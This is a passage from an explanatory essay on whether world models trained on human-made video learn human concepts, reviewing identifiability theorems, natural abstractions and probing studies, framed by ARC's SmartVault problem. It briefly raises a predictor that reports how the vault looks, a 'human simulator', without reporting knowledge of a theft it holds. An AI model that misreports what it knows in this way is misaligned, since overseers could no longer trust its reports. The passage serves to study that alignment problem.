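The variables in z are independent, and each follows a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Let R be any rotation, and define

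z* = Rz and A* = AR⁻¹

Then A*z* = AR⁻¹Rz = Az = x, so the new variables and the new matrix produce the same recording. The new variables are also independent and standard Gaussian, because a Gaussian with the same spread in every direction has the same distribution after a rotation, and so no amount of data can favour z over z*.

In the vault, let z1 be how far the diamond sits to one side of its usual place, and z2 the brightness of the lamp, both in standard deviations from the average. A rotation of 45 degrees gives

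u = (z1 − z2)/√2 and v = (z1 + z2)/√2

Nobody has a word for u or v, but a model that uses them forecasts the footage just as well. A linear probe, which multiplies each internal variable by a weight and adds up the results, can still recover the diamond's position from them with the right weights, since z1 = (u + v)/√2.

Mixing variables does more harm when someone wants to change one than when they only want to read it. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must slide a cup to the left without moving a nearby knife. If one learned variable mixes the two positions, a correction meant for the cup can also shift the knife. The vault's owner only wants to read the diamond's position, so she can tolerate a rotation.

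Nonlinear remixing is a bigger problem. Suppose we rotate each point of the Gaussian cloud about the centre by an angle that grows with its distance from the centre. The cloud as a whole looks the same, but straight lines through it become spirals, and no fixed set of weights recovers z1 everywhere. Anyone who knows the rule for the rotation can reverse it, but a network could in principle stack many such rotations in different directions, and a probe would have to discover them all. Cryptographers design scramblings that are quick to apply and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible to reverse without a key. There is no reason to think gradient descent would produce one of those, but if it did, the forecasts would not reveal it.

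Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that the problem is general. In a disentangled representation, each learned variable responds to a single factor in the world. For any two or more independent hidden variables z whose distribution has a density, there are infinitely many one-to-one remixings f for which f(z) has the same distribution as z, although nearly everywhere each new variable depends on every old one. Worlds built on z and f(z) can therefore produce the same distribution of images. A method given only the images cannot determine which world produced them, so its variables must be entangled with respect to at least one of z and f(z).

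They also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven collections of simple images, with 50 random starting points for each setting. The starting point and the settings seemed to matter more than the method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels.

The theorem covers every possible data set, but real ones may have structure that helps. Locatello and colleagues conclude that success requires built-in preferences in the method and matching structure in the data. In *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), they add that some models may naturally settle on the disentangled solution in practice. The theorem also concerns single images, not sequences. Anyone who thinks that human-made cameras or the structure of the world lead to human variables therefore has to name the structure in the footage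 that rules out the remixed alternatives.

### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Hidden variables are identifiable if the observed data, together with stated assumptions, determine them up to a known kind of relabelling. Theorists have proved identifiability in settings where the variables' statistics change over time, the data include side information such as labels, experiments intervene on the variables, or each variable affects only a few observations. Footage of the vault has some of this structure, because its frames are in order and the predictor receives the vault's actions as input.

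Klindt and colleagues used the order of the frames. They studied LeJEPA, which trains a network to give neighbouring observations similar internal descriptions while keeping the descriptions as a whole close to a standard Gaussian. Like V-JEPA 2, it works with learned summaries and leaves the pixels alone. In their model world, each hidden variable drifts from one frame to the next:

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × fresh Gaussian noise

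where ρ lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the old value carries over. Every network that does as well as possible on this training then has internal variables equal to a rotation or reflection of the true ones.

The proof splits any function of a hidden variable into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. The linear part has a correlation of ρ from one frame to the next, the quadratic part ρ² and the cubic part ρ³. If ρ is 0.9, these correlations are 0.9, 0.81 and about 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion of the variables therefore makes the descriptions of neighbouring frames less alike, so training rules out the spiral and leaves only the rotation, which a linear probe can undo.

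Klindt and colleagues proved that only the Gaussian world gives the linear guarantee among worlds whose variables are independent, keep the same distribution over time and change by adding noise. They accept that observations alone cannot establish whether the real world's variables are Gaussian. *Beyond Gaussian Worlds* (2026) extends the theory to variables that lie on curved surfaces, such as the direction from which a camera views an object. When the training method assumes the wrong shape, the learned variables are distorted.

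The vault's predictor also receives planned actions. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, asked when training on data that includes actions recovers both the hidden state and its response to each action. They assume that the next state is a linear function of the present state and the action, plus noise. Their result requires two conditions, both of which depend on how the people or system controlling the vault chose the actions in the training data.

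One condition is that

λmin > (λmax)²

where λmin and λmax are the predictable shares of the variance for the least and the most predictable combinations of hidden variables. Suppose the diamond's position is 90% predictable and a thief's position is 50% predictable. The square of the diamond's position is then 81% predictable, which makes a distorted copy of the diamond's position easier to forecast than the thief's. Since 0.5 is less than 0.81, the guarantee lapses.

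The other condition is that actions vary even when the state is the same. If the vault drops its shutters whenever the alarm sounds and never otherwise, a model trained on the recordings cannot separate the effect of the shutters from that of whatever else accompanies an alarm. Zhang and colleagues proved that when some kind of action varies very little, a model can have a small training error and still be far wrong about actions nobody tried. This is a problem for the SmartVault because its search looks for unusual sequences of actions. *I Act Therefore I Am* (2026) uses actions to recover individual variables, not just a rotation of them, but again only under a particular model of how actions and noise combine.

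Recordings of purposeful movement can also make the variables harder to recover. Klindt and colleagues trained encoders on rendered images of a robot arm with two joints. When the joint angles wandered at random, as the theory assumes, a linear probe accounted for up to 95% of the variation in the angles. They then used images of the arm controlled by a program trained to reach for targets. With pairs of images eight frames apart, the probe accounted for 80% of the variation in one joint and 78% in the other. With consecutive frames, it accounted for 71% in one joint and none in the other.

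The target-reaching recordings violated several of the theory's assumptions at once, so the experiment does not show that purpose itself caused the worse result. It does give a reason not to assume that recordings made with a purpose, as most human recordings are, bring a model closer to the variables people would name.

Zheng and colleagues remove the remaining rotation by looking at which observed variables each hidden variable affects. In the vault, moving the diamond a little changes only the pixels around the pedestal, while changing the lamp changes every pixel. The mixed variables u and v both affect every pixel, so the original pair has fewer dependencies. If no two hidden variables affect exactly the same observed variables, and their effects do not cancel out, the description with the fewest dependencies uses the original variables, up to their order and signs.

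The result depends on what counts as an observed variable. If the observed variables are raw pixels and the diamond can appear anywhere in view, its horizontal and vertical positions can both affect every pixel, so the condition fails. A different set of sensors might satisfy it.

The vault example also violates a more basic assumption behind all these guarantees, that an observation contains the full hidden state. A thief who puts a flawless picture in front of the lens makes two different states look the same. *Identifiability Without Gaussianity* (2026) notes that no model that works from pixels can then tell the states apart. The predictor may still do so from earlier footage and the planned actions, but the theorems about single observations do not cover that case.

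These proofs also don't show that the recovered variables are the ones people use. In each proof, the "true" variables are whatever the theorist put into the model world. The real vault can be described in terms of atoms or in terms of diamonds and doors, and something outside the proofs has to favour the second description.

### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed an answer. His natural abstraction hypothesis combines three claims.

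1. Abstractability: for most physical systems, a summary with far fewer dimensions than the system itself captures the information that matters far away.
2. Human compatibility: these summaries are the abstractions people use in everyday thought and language.
3. Convergence: a wide variety of minds and machines learn and use approximately the same summaries.

"Far away" can mean distant in space or in time. A diamond's position on the pedestal affects tomorrow's footage, but the jitter of its atoms doesn't, so the position is a good candidate for such a summary. Wentworth and his co-author David Lorell also point to how babies learn words. A baby can pick up a new word from a handful of examples, so she must have mostly worked out the possible meanings before she heard it.

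Some of the three claims could be true without the others. For example, compact summaries might exist, and machines might converge on them, while people use different ones. *The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* argues that the more natural human abstractions are, the less a developer should have to give up to make a model interpretable.

*Abstractions are not Natural* argues against convergence, claiming that systems share abstractions almost entirely because the systems themselves are alike. If one system has a colour camera and another has a black-and-white one, only the first is likely to form the concept "blue". According to the essay, systems must also have similar surroundings, memory limits and goals to share abstractions.

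This objection supports both sides in the vault case. If shared senses and surroundings produce shared concepts, a camera matched to human eyes in a room full of human objects should help the predictor form human concepts. But a large predictor has far more memory than a person and a different goal, and by the same reasoning those differences are a reason to expect different concepts.

The defender who replied to the pixel game rejects most of the list, arguing that systems need to deal with mostly the same environment but do not need similar sensors. The more their sensors differ, the more capable they have to be before they converge on the same abstractions. People cannot see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts once science was good enough. Weaker systems use only some of the natural abstractions, and similar sensors push them toward the same ones. On this view, human-shaped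 data matters most for weak predictors, while a strong predictor would have our abstractions and many that we lack. The defender also accepts that it would count against the hypothesis if capable systems with different goals and constraints failed to converge.

Another commenter adds to the pixel game a second player who scores by the grid's rim and middle. Each player has to learn the other's categories to predict its moves, much as a predictor of chess games needs some equivalent of "pawn". But a predictor that learned what thieves look for could still describe the vault's physical contents in entirely different terms.

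A reader of Wentworth's *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* raised a difficulty with human compatibility. Human brains are nearly identical in design, yet different languages, cultures and academic fields come up with different abstractions. This point is stronger for colour words and theoretical terms than for solid objects such as diamonds, much as Del Rivo's distinction between perceptual and theoretical concepts would suggest. A critical review, *Natural Abstractions*, separates the claim that many systems learn similar abstractions from the mathematical claim that those abstractions are information that many parts of the world carry redundantly.

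### Natural latents

*Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) turned the mathematical claim into a theorem about translation. Alice and Bob each have a probabilistic model that explains the same environment with its own latent variables. Let X1 and X2 be two parts of what they observe, and let Λ be a latent variable in either model. The theorem uses three conditions.

1. Agreement on observables: Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of values of X1 and X2.
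2. Mediation: once the value of Λ is known, X1 and X2 are independent, so that P(X1, X2 | Λ) = P(X1 | Λ) × P(X2 | Λ).
3. Redundancy: X1 alone determines Λ, and so does X2 alone.

A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. It satisfies redundancy because any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to estimate it, and it approximately satisfies mediation because, once the temperature is known, the details of one chunk give almost no information about a distant one.

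Suppose Alice and Bob agree on the observables and each uses a latent that satisfies mediation. Bob's latent is then guaranteed to determine Alice's, whichever one he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, she can read it from either X1 or X2 alone, so it is part of the information they share. All of that shared information has to pass through Bob's latent, so his latent determines hers. Conversely, Bob could use X1 itself or X2 itself as his latent, since each trivially satisfies mediation. If Alice's latent is a function of Bob's in both cases, then X1 alone determines it and so does X2 alone, which makes it natural.

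The conditions seldom hold exactly, but the result still holds approximately when they are slightly off. Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin of unknown bias flipped in two batches of 1,000. The two batches nearly always have the same median, and knowing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the median of the first. The theorem then guarantees that knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median.

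Let X1 and X2 be footage from two cameras in the vault. On an ordinary night, a person can tell from either one whether the diamond is on its pedestal. The diamond's presence is not a natural latent, because both cameras also record the lamp's brightness, which the diamond does not account for. But one half of the theorem needs only redundancy for the person's variable and mediation for the predictor's. If the predictor's latent variables account for everything the cameras have in common, they determine whether the diamond is there, even if the predictor uses the 50 surface variables. This is the best theoretical reason to expect a predictor's variables to contain the human one, and it would apply equally to two cameras that no person had designed.

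The guarantee puts no limit on how hard the translation can be, which makes it weaker than it looks. Bob's latent could be the raw footage from the first camera, in which case "translating" it means recognising a diamond in the footage. It could also be a thoroughly scrambled version of the variables Alice uses. Wentworth and Lorell expect that systems with a narrow channel somewhere between input and forecast will often represent natural latents at that point, since a natural latent is the smallest variable that suffices. They offer this as an intuition, without proof. They also note that some sets of observables have no natural latent.

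The theorem also requires the predictor and the person to agree on the observables, which is a problem because the predictor is supposed to forecast better than people do. The theorem tolerates disagreement about other observations, so it can still apply to ordinary nights. On a night when the thief has put a flawless picture in front of each camera, each set of footage determines only that something *looks* like a diamond. For a person who relies on redundancy between cameras, the theorem then guarantees a translation of the appearance, which is also what the human simulator reports.

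### Choosing the pieces

Wentworth and Lorell first have to assume that Alice and Bob "can agree (or converge)" on a way to split their observations into X1 and X2. They usually picture parts that are separate in space or time, though the mathematics allows any split. Choosing sensors is one way to split the observations, and the choice can change the answer.

Suppose a vault has four sensors and no camera. Two sensors detect whether the diamond is present, two detect whether a lamp is on, and all four are always right. The diamond has a 50% chance of being present, and the lamp independently has a 50% chance of being on.

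| X1 | X2 | Natural latent |
|---|---|---|
| One diamond sensor and one lamp sensor | One diamond sensor and one lamp sensor | Diamond and lamp together |
| Both diamond sensors | Both lamp sensors | None, apart from a constant |
| One diamond sensor | The other three sensors | Diamond |

Every row has the same readings with the same probabilities, and only the grouping differs. Wentworth and Lorell also regroup observations, to get better bounds. The error in their guarantee grows with the number of separate observations, so for 1,000 rolls of a biased die they suggest treating the first 500 rolls as one observation and the last 500 as another. In a summary published by the Topos Institute, Wentworth writes that "we can pick the chunks" of the world so that the summaries are low-dimensional. If people choose the chunks, some of the naturalness may come from their choice.

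However, regrouping the four sensors changes what a theorist can prove about a predictor trained on all of them without changing its training data. Installing a second diamond sensor does change the data, because it creates a correlation that the predictor has to account for. People's choice of sensors can therefore influence what a predictor learns by recording some facts redundantly. The two sensors in ARC's Game of Life example do this for gliders, which are the main reason their readings are correlated.

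Forecasting also divides footage into past and future, a split that no person chose. A predictor that must compress the past into a small internal state before it forecasts needs that state to account for everything the past and future footage have in common. The state must then determine any fact that someone could read from the past footage alone and also from the future footage alone. A predictor that can look back at every earlier frame doesn't need to form such a state, because the past footage itself can serve as the latent.

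Where the pressure exists, it favours variables that track lasting things, including the dust on the lens as well as the diamond, the door and the pedestal.

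## What predictors of motion and video have been found to represent

Many different sets of variables can produce a good forecast. Accurate prediction is therefore weak evidence for the third premise of the argument from human-made cameras, which holds that predictors form human concepts a probe can read. A successful probe is better evidence, but it doesn't show that the predictor uses the variable the probe reads to make its forecasts.

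If a network passed its input frames unchanged to every layer, a large probe could find the diamond in any layer by doing all the recognition itself. Researchers often prefer linear probes because they can do much less of the recognition themselves. But even a linear probe may find a variable that later layers ignore. To show that the predictor uses a variable, researchers have to change the activity that carries it and check that the forecast changes to match, or test the predictor in situations where different variables would lead to different forecasts.

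### Pendulums, lava lamps and flames

One small experiment comes close to ARC's setup. In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) trained networks on videos of nine physical systems, including a single pendulum, a double pendulum (one pendulum hanging from the end of another), a lava lamp and a fire. Each network took in two consecutive frames and forecast the next two, pixel by pixel. Each frame contained 49,152 numbers, although describing a swinging pendulum takes only two, the angle of its arm and how fast that angle is changing.

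The researchers first trained a forecasting network whose narrowest layer held far more numbers than were needed to describe the system. They then estimated how many of those numbers varied independently. If the layer's activity depends on d variables, the number of recorded states within a small distance r of a given state grows in proportion to r^d, so counting neighbours at different distances gives an estimate of d. Finally, they trained a second network to compress the layer's activity into exactly that many variables and reconstruct it from them.

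Physicists describe a double pendulum with four variables, an angle and an angular velocity for each arm. Chen and colleagues' method estimated 4.7, according to Columbia Engineering (2022), the researchers' own faculty. They rounded their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and velocities come in pairs, so this step relied on some human knowledge of physics. The method gave 8 variables for a lava lamp and 24 for flames, but nobody knows the right answer for either.

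It is less clear whether the four variables were the ones physicists use. Chen and colleagues trained a small five-layer network to compute the physicists' variables from the learned ones, using labels for 30% of the data. The errors were about 10 degrees for each arm's angle, and 88 and 127 degrees a second for the two angular velocities. When they instead used the four directions in which the activity of the original 8,192-number layer varied most, the errors in the angles were 29 and 46 degrees. The learned variables therefore contained a good deal of information about the physicists' variables, but extracting it took a nonlinear probe and labelled examples.

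The researchers also tried to interpret the learned variables one by one. According to Columbia Engineering, two of them loosely matched the angles of the arms. The other two matched none of the velocities, energies and combinations that the researchers tested. Each time they restarted the program, it found the same number of variables, but the variables were different.

Chen and colleagues could run forecasts through the learned variables alone, which shows that these variables were in use. These forecasts stayed stable over many steps, while forecasts from the wider layers soon blurred. So the network predicted well and people could partly read their own variables from it, but it used a different set of variables to forecast.

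This is some evidence against the argument from human-shaped data. An ordinary colour camera filmed a manufactured object in the middle of the frame, and the footage still did not single out the variables people use. The networks were small, though, and each was trained on only one system. A network that has to predict pendulums, doors and falling cups might benefit more from variables that work for all of them. The related method in *Automated Discovery of Operable Dynamics from Videos* (2024) also requires the learned variables to change smoothly over time. This rules out badly scrambled variables, but not smooth mixtures of angle and velocity.

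Two other results are relevant to the vault. When Chen and colleagues narrowed the forecasting network's layer to the estimated number of variables, training failed, so they needed a second network. Ordinary training can therefore miss a compact description that exists. They also covered part of the input frame with a coloured square to imitate something blocking the camera. Forecasts that ran through the compact variables were disrupted least, probably because those variables described only the pendulum and could not also represent the square. In a vault, such a predictor might have a convenient variable for the diamond but none for the thief's screen.

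### Planetary orbits and the law of gravitation

Planets are a useful test because people have two good ways to predict them. Kepler described each orbit as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. Newton derived the orbits from a force, which also explains tides and falling apples:

F = G × m1 × m2 / r²

where m1 and m2 are the masses of the sun and the planet, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

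Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a network that predicts orbits would arrive at Newton's version. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. It had 109 million parameters. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

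To find out what the network had learned, they used a procedure they call an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to generalise in one way rather than another when a few examples allow several. Unlike an ordinary probe, this procedure does not read the network's internal activity.

1. Write down the variables the network is suspected of having learned. Here these were the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies.
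2. Make up 100 small training sets of 100 examples each. In each set, the target is a different weighted sum of those variables.
3. Train a separate copy of the network on each set.
4. Run all 100 copies on orbits that were not in the small sets.
5. For each pair of orbits, check how well the outputs for one predict the outputs for the other across the 100 copies. Compare the result with that of a simple model that receives the true variables.

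If the orbit network generalises from Newton's variables, two orbits in nearly the same state should get similar outputs from every copy, and orbits in very different states should not. But it often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for nearly identical ones.

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network to predict the force itself. They gave it the true force at 1% of the points along the orbits in our solar system, and it predicted the force at the remaining points poorly. They also trained it on force magnitudes from thousands of simulated systems and used symbolic regression, a search for a short formula that fits the data, to find the law its outputs implied. They found a different law for each of five samples of solar systems. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m1)), which does not involve distance. A simple method that received the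 true variables led to Newton's law in all five samples.

A planet's own mass affects the force on it but has almost no effect on its path around a much heavier sun, so representing the mass would barely improve a predictor's accuracy. This could explain at most part of the failure. In the solar-system test, the researchers rescaled the forces along each orbit so that the largest was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with masses in the same range, and the implied law was again wrong, with the force falling off exponentially with distance.

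A more serious limit is that the procedure measures how a network generalises *after further training*. A network might compute something like a force while it predicts orbits and still learn a shortcut when retrained on a hundred examples. The results make this less likely but don't exclude it.

Vafa and colleagues had reason to avoid ordinary probes, because a probe that can read several different descriptions of the world from the same activity cannot show which one the network uses. The choice of description also affects the result. In earlier work on networks trained on the board game Othello, probes gave different results depending on whether researchers labelled the pieces by colour or by whether they belonged to the player whose turn it was. A researcher who chose slightly different labels might wrongly conclude that the network does not represent the board.

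Vafa and colleagues also studied Othello. Their networks saw only lists of moves, and nearly all the moves they predicted were legal. When the researchers trained one of them further to output the board, it often got the board wrong. Yet the legal moves on the wrong board were frequently the same as on the true one. A score makes the pattern clearer:

score = 1 − probability that two different boards receive the same output

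For the transformer, this score was 0.625 for pairs of boards with different legal moves but 0.458 for pairs with the same legal moves. The transformer tended to merge boards with the same legal moves.

A similar tendency in the vault's predictor would be worrying, since a diamond and a good fake allow the same next frame. Still, learning to predict moves had evidently given the Othello networks much of the information about the board, though not in the form people would choose. When Vafa and colleagues trained transformers to predict which colour had more pieces, one already trained on Othello moves was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one with no earlier training.

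### Kepler's variables or Newton's

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure to how the network received the positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate symbol, much as a language model treats words. Each symbol was initially represented by a random list of numbers, so the network had to learn from the data that bin 3,000 lies next to bin 3,001.

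The network learned position only roughly. Liu and colleagues fitted a linear probe to the symbols in the original trained network and recovered the true coordinates with an R² of about 0.86. Points on a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that represents position this imprecisely cannot compute distances accurately, and it needs distances to compute the force.

In smaller experiments on simple waves, they measured how this depends on the amount of data and the number of bins:

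1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

where D is the number of training symbols and V the number of bins. Doubling the data divides the shortfall by about 2.2, while doubling the number of bins multiplies it by about 2.5. Finer bins record positions more precisely, yet they made position harder to read from the network. A human choice about how to record the data thus affected a human variable in a way that had nothing to do with which concepts people use.

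Liu and colleagues then gave the network continuous coordinates. This removed the problem with the bins, but small errors now built up from step to step until a predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the past positions during training made the network more robust. With the best settings for each method, continuous coordinates gave more accurate forecasts than bins.

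Newton's force still did not emerge clearly until they limited how much of the past the network could see. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2 × r(t) − r(t − Δt) + Δt² × a(t)

where r(t) is the planet's position at time t and a(t) is its acceleration, which gravity determines. The two latest positions therefore suffice, provided the network can work out the acceleration. With a hundred past positions, it can instead fit an ellipse and continue the curve. Linear probes for the two kinds of variable gave these results.

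| | Network sees 2 past positions | Network sees 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| R² for the force | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| R² for the ellipse's size, shape and orientation | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Accuracy of long forecasts | Lower | Higher |

The orbits were the same in both cases, but a setting of the network determined whether Kepler's variables or Newton's were easier to read. This supports the view that data alone do not fix a predictor's concepts, but it does not show that the concepts will be alien, since people invented both ellipses and forces. A network that has learned Kepler's variables could fail a test that looks only for Newton's. That may not be what happened in the original experiment, where the network represented position poorly.

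The figures of 0.9 also show that a probe alone can mislead. The network with a hundred past positions seems to work mainly from ellipses, yet a linear probe recovers 90% of the variation in the force. In these experiments the strength of gravity was the same everywhere, so the force depended only on the planet's position. A network that transforms position through several layers may make many such quantities roughly readable without using any of them. Even a figure of 0.999 establishes only that the force can be read from the network. Showing that the network relies on the force would require altering its internal representation of the force and checking whether the planet's predicted path changes accordingly.

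### Video generators outside their training range

Liu and colleagues speculate that a network has to learn the underlying mechanism, as Newton did, to predict situations very unlike its training data. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, had already tested video generators in such situations. They simulated two-dimensional scenes in which a ball moved at constant speed, two balls collided, or a ball fell along a curve. Each generator was given the first three frames of a clip and produced the rest. The researchers then measured the balls' velocities in the generated video.

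The largest generator in the main comparison had 310 million parameters and trained on 3 million videos. For a ball moving at constant speed, its velocity error was 0.012 when the ball's size and speed were within the training range, close to the 0.010 that the measuring method gives on a perfect video. Outside that range, the error was 0.427. More training data did not reliably reduce the error outside the range. For a generator with 89.5 million parameters, it was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

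The generators did better with new combinations of familiar things. In a second set of experiments, each scene contained four of eight kinds of object. When the training videos covered 6 of the 70 possible combinations, human judges found 67% of the test videos physically implausible. With 60 combinations and ten times as many training videos, the figure fell to 10%. Because variety and quantity grew together, the result doesn't show which mattered more.

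Kang and colleagues conclude that the generators were copying the nearest training example. After training on fast balls that moved in both directions, a generator could make a slow ball turn round, although nothing had pushed it. They also tested which attributes determined the nearest example by putting them in conflict. In one test, all the balls in the training videos were red and all the squares were blue. Given a red square, the generator could turn it into a ball right after the first few frames. Across such tests, colour mattered most, then size, then velocity, then shape.

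Unlike a probe, this test shows what the generators rely on. When colour and shape were equally informative in training, the generator relied on colour. This may be because a wrong colour produces a larger error. Repainting a square changes every pixel in it, whereas replacing it with the largest circle that fits inside leaves 79% of them unchanged. Training that penalises errors across the picture would therefore favour getting the colour right. But the researchers chose all four attributes, so the ranking cannot show whether the generators also relied on something the researchers had not listed.

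A video generator that gives shape the least weight could mistake a fake for the diamond in the vault, since the two may differ mainly in cut. But a generator that fails outside its training range is not an example of ARC's problem. If a predictor forecasts wrongly because it has only matched the scene to one from its training data, it has no hidden knowledge of the theft to report.

The generators that Kang and colleagues trained were small by current standards, but *World Models* (2026), a survey of the field, describes more recent ones as also capturing statistical regularities that go along with physical behaviour without enforcing physical laws. Most well-known generators also take a written prompt, which makes their output harder to interpret. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a generated video because of the dynamics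 of the scene or because the prompt mentions it falling. The prompt supplies human concepts directly, and the vault's predictor has no prompt.

### Objects that vanish

Developmental psychologists test what infants expect by showing them impossible events, such as a ball that rolls behind a screen and never comes out, and timing how long they look. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* applies the same idea to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. It too predicts summaries of video and not pixels, so a natural measure of surprise is

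surprise = distance between the predicted summary of the next frames and their actual summary

The researchers showed the model pairs of videos that were identical except for one impossible event. The model got a pair right if its prediction error was higher for the impossible video, so guessing would score 50%. It needed no extra training for the test. The best version scored 98% on IntPhys, a collection of simulated scenes, but only 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel, two other collections.

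A smaller version, trained only on YouTube tutorials, gave more detailed results. The researchers compared it with untrained networks of the same design.

| What the impossible video violates | Collection | Trained | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects don't vanish or appear from nowhere | IntPhys | 85.7% | 51.4% |
| Objects move along unbroken paths | IntPhys | 86.3% | 51.2% |
| Objects keep their shape | IntPhys | 83.7% | 51.7% |
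| Unsupported objects fall | GRASP | 98.1% | 58.4% |
| Moving objects keep moving | GRASP | 62.0% | 54.3% |
| Objects keep their colour; solid objects block one another; collisions change motion | GRASP | No significant gain | |

The scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose, for each model and property, the number of past frames that gave the best result. They are still good evidence that training on natural video makes a model's predictions depend on whether objects persist. This matters for the vault, where the main question is whether an object is still there. The poor results on collisions and solidity are less encouraging, since a thief has to get through walls and doors. The researchers suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos or too fast for the model's frame rate.

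Measuring surprise provides different evidence from a probe. If a model's prediction error jumps when a ball fails to reappear, something in the model that depends on the ball must affect its predictions. But the test doesn't show whether the model represents the ball as a human would. Its predictions could depend on a single variable for the ball's position, or on a large set of expectations about edges and textures that happen to fail when the ball doesn't reappear.

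The researchers also trained separate models on each of three video collections. Models trained on the acted-out motions of Something-Something scored little better than chance. Those trained on Kinetics did better, and those trained on tutorials did best. The tutorials total about 15 years of video, compared with three months for the other two collections combined, but quantity cannot fully explain the difference. A model trained on only 128 hours of tutorials still scored over 70% on every property in the IntPhys test, and the Something-Something clips, at a few seconds each, probably total at least 128 hours.

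So the model learned least about whether objects persist from the collection in which people most deliberately staged the motions. The staging may not be the cause, because the collections also differ in clip length and in how much happens in each clip. But the comparison doesn't support the idea that a model learns a basic human concept more readily from footage that people direct more tightly.

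VideoMAEv2, which predicts pixels, scored only slightly above untrained networks. This may be the least favourable result for ARC's predictor, which forecasts the footage itself. V-JEPA's success seems to depend on predicting summaries instead of pixels. Two large language models that could also take in video did no better than VideoMAEv2, but the researchers caution that neither result shows that such models cannot learn intuitive physics.

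### Speed, direction and impossible events inside video models

In *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on every layer of models from the same two families, VideoMAE-v2 and three sizes of V-JEPA 2. One task was to tell possible from impossible events in IntPhys. In the first third of V-JEPA 2's layers, the probes did little better than chance. Accuracy then rose sharply to between 85% and 95%, peaked in the middle layers and fell toward the output.

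The largest VideoMAE-v2 model showed a similar jump, though smaller versions did not do so reliably. In the surprise test, by contrast, a pixel-predicting model from the same family had scored close to chance on the same kind of video. A probe can apparently detect the difference between possible and impossible events inside a model even when the model's prediction errors hardly reflect it. The two tests are not quite comparable, because the probes learned from labelled examples, and because errors in texture may outweigh the error from a vanished ball when a model predicts pixels. Still, a researcher who ran only the probe would have judged the model very differently from one who ran only the surprise test.

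Joseph and colleagues generated videos of a single ball with a known velocity and acceleration. Linear probes could read the ball's speed from the models' earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through. Direction became readable at the same depth in scenes with several objects. The models' activity fitted speed and direction better than the horizontal and vertical components that physics textbooks often use. Speed and direction are also familiar quantities to people, and arguably closer to how they talk about moving things.

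These results support the third premise well if it requires only that a probe can read human variables, because probes can read speed, direction and whether an event is possible. But the predictors represent these variables differently from a physics textbook or a video game simulator, which stores each object's velocity once and uses it for every calculation. V-JEPA 2 spreads the direction of motion over tens of separate components, with similar directions producing similar activity all the way round the circle. The researchers had to adjust dozens of these components together to control the direction represented, whereas in language models a change along very few dimensions is often enough.

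The models also did not seem to use direction to detect impossible motion, though judging whether a ball has followed an impossible path would seem to require knowing which way it was going. The components that carried direction were nearly at right angles to those that separated possible from impossible events. Someone who found a clear "direction" variable with a probe and assumed that the model used it for this judgment would probably have been wrong.

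Joseph and colleagues found that some attention heads, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different places in the input, work on small neighbourhoods in space and time. Suppressing this local processing about a third of the way through the network substantially damaged performance on the tasks involving physics and the order of events, but had little effect on recognising the contents of still photographs. Judgments about physics and about the order of events therefore depend on the same early processing, but the intervention doesn't show that either depends on a variable people would recognise.

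All of these probes read the encoder, the part of the model that turns video into internal activity. In V-JEPA 2, a separate network uses that activity to make the forecast. A human variable may be easy to read from the encoder even if the second network doesn't use it. For the vault, the missing experiment is to change an object's encoded position and check whether the object's position in the forecast changes to match.

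## Experiments that change how human-shaped the training data are

A probe can show that a network has a human concept, but not why. The concept may come from the way people made the recordings, or from the structure of the scene, which other recordings would have captured too. To separate these explanations, researchers have to change the human element in the data, train the network again and compare the two networks.

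### What a clean test would hold fixed

The cleanest test would use a simulated vault, because the experimenters would know where every object was. They would film the same events twice, once with a virtual camera aimed by a person and once with a camera aimed at random. To test sensor design, they would keep the aim the same and change what the camera registers. They would then train the same type of predictor on each set of footage, at several sizes and with several random seeds, and measure how easily a probe can extract human concepts from each one.

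One way to measure how hard it is to read the diamond's position from a predictor is to count the labelled examples, N, that a linear probe needs to reach a chosen accuracy on new footage. For example, if a probe needs 1,000 examples with the predictor trained on random footage and only 100 with the one trained on aimed footage, then aiming the camera has reduced N tenfold.

This would not yet support the argument from human-made cameras, because aiming could make the 50 surface variables from the toy calculation cheaper to read as well. The experimenters would need to compare the two:

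human advantage = (N random ÷ N aimed, for a variable people use) ÷ (N random ÷ N aimed, for a variable they don't use)

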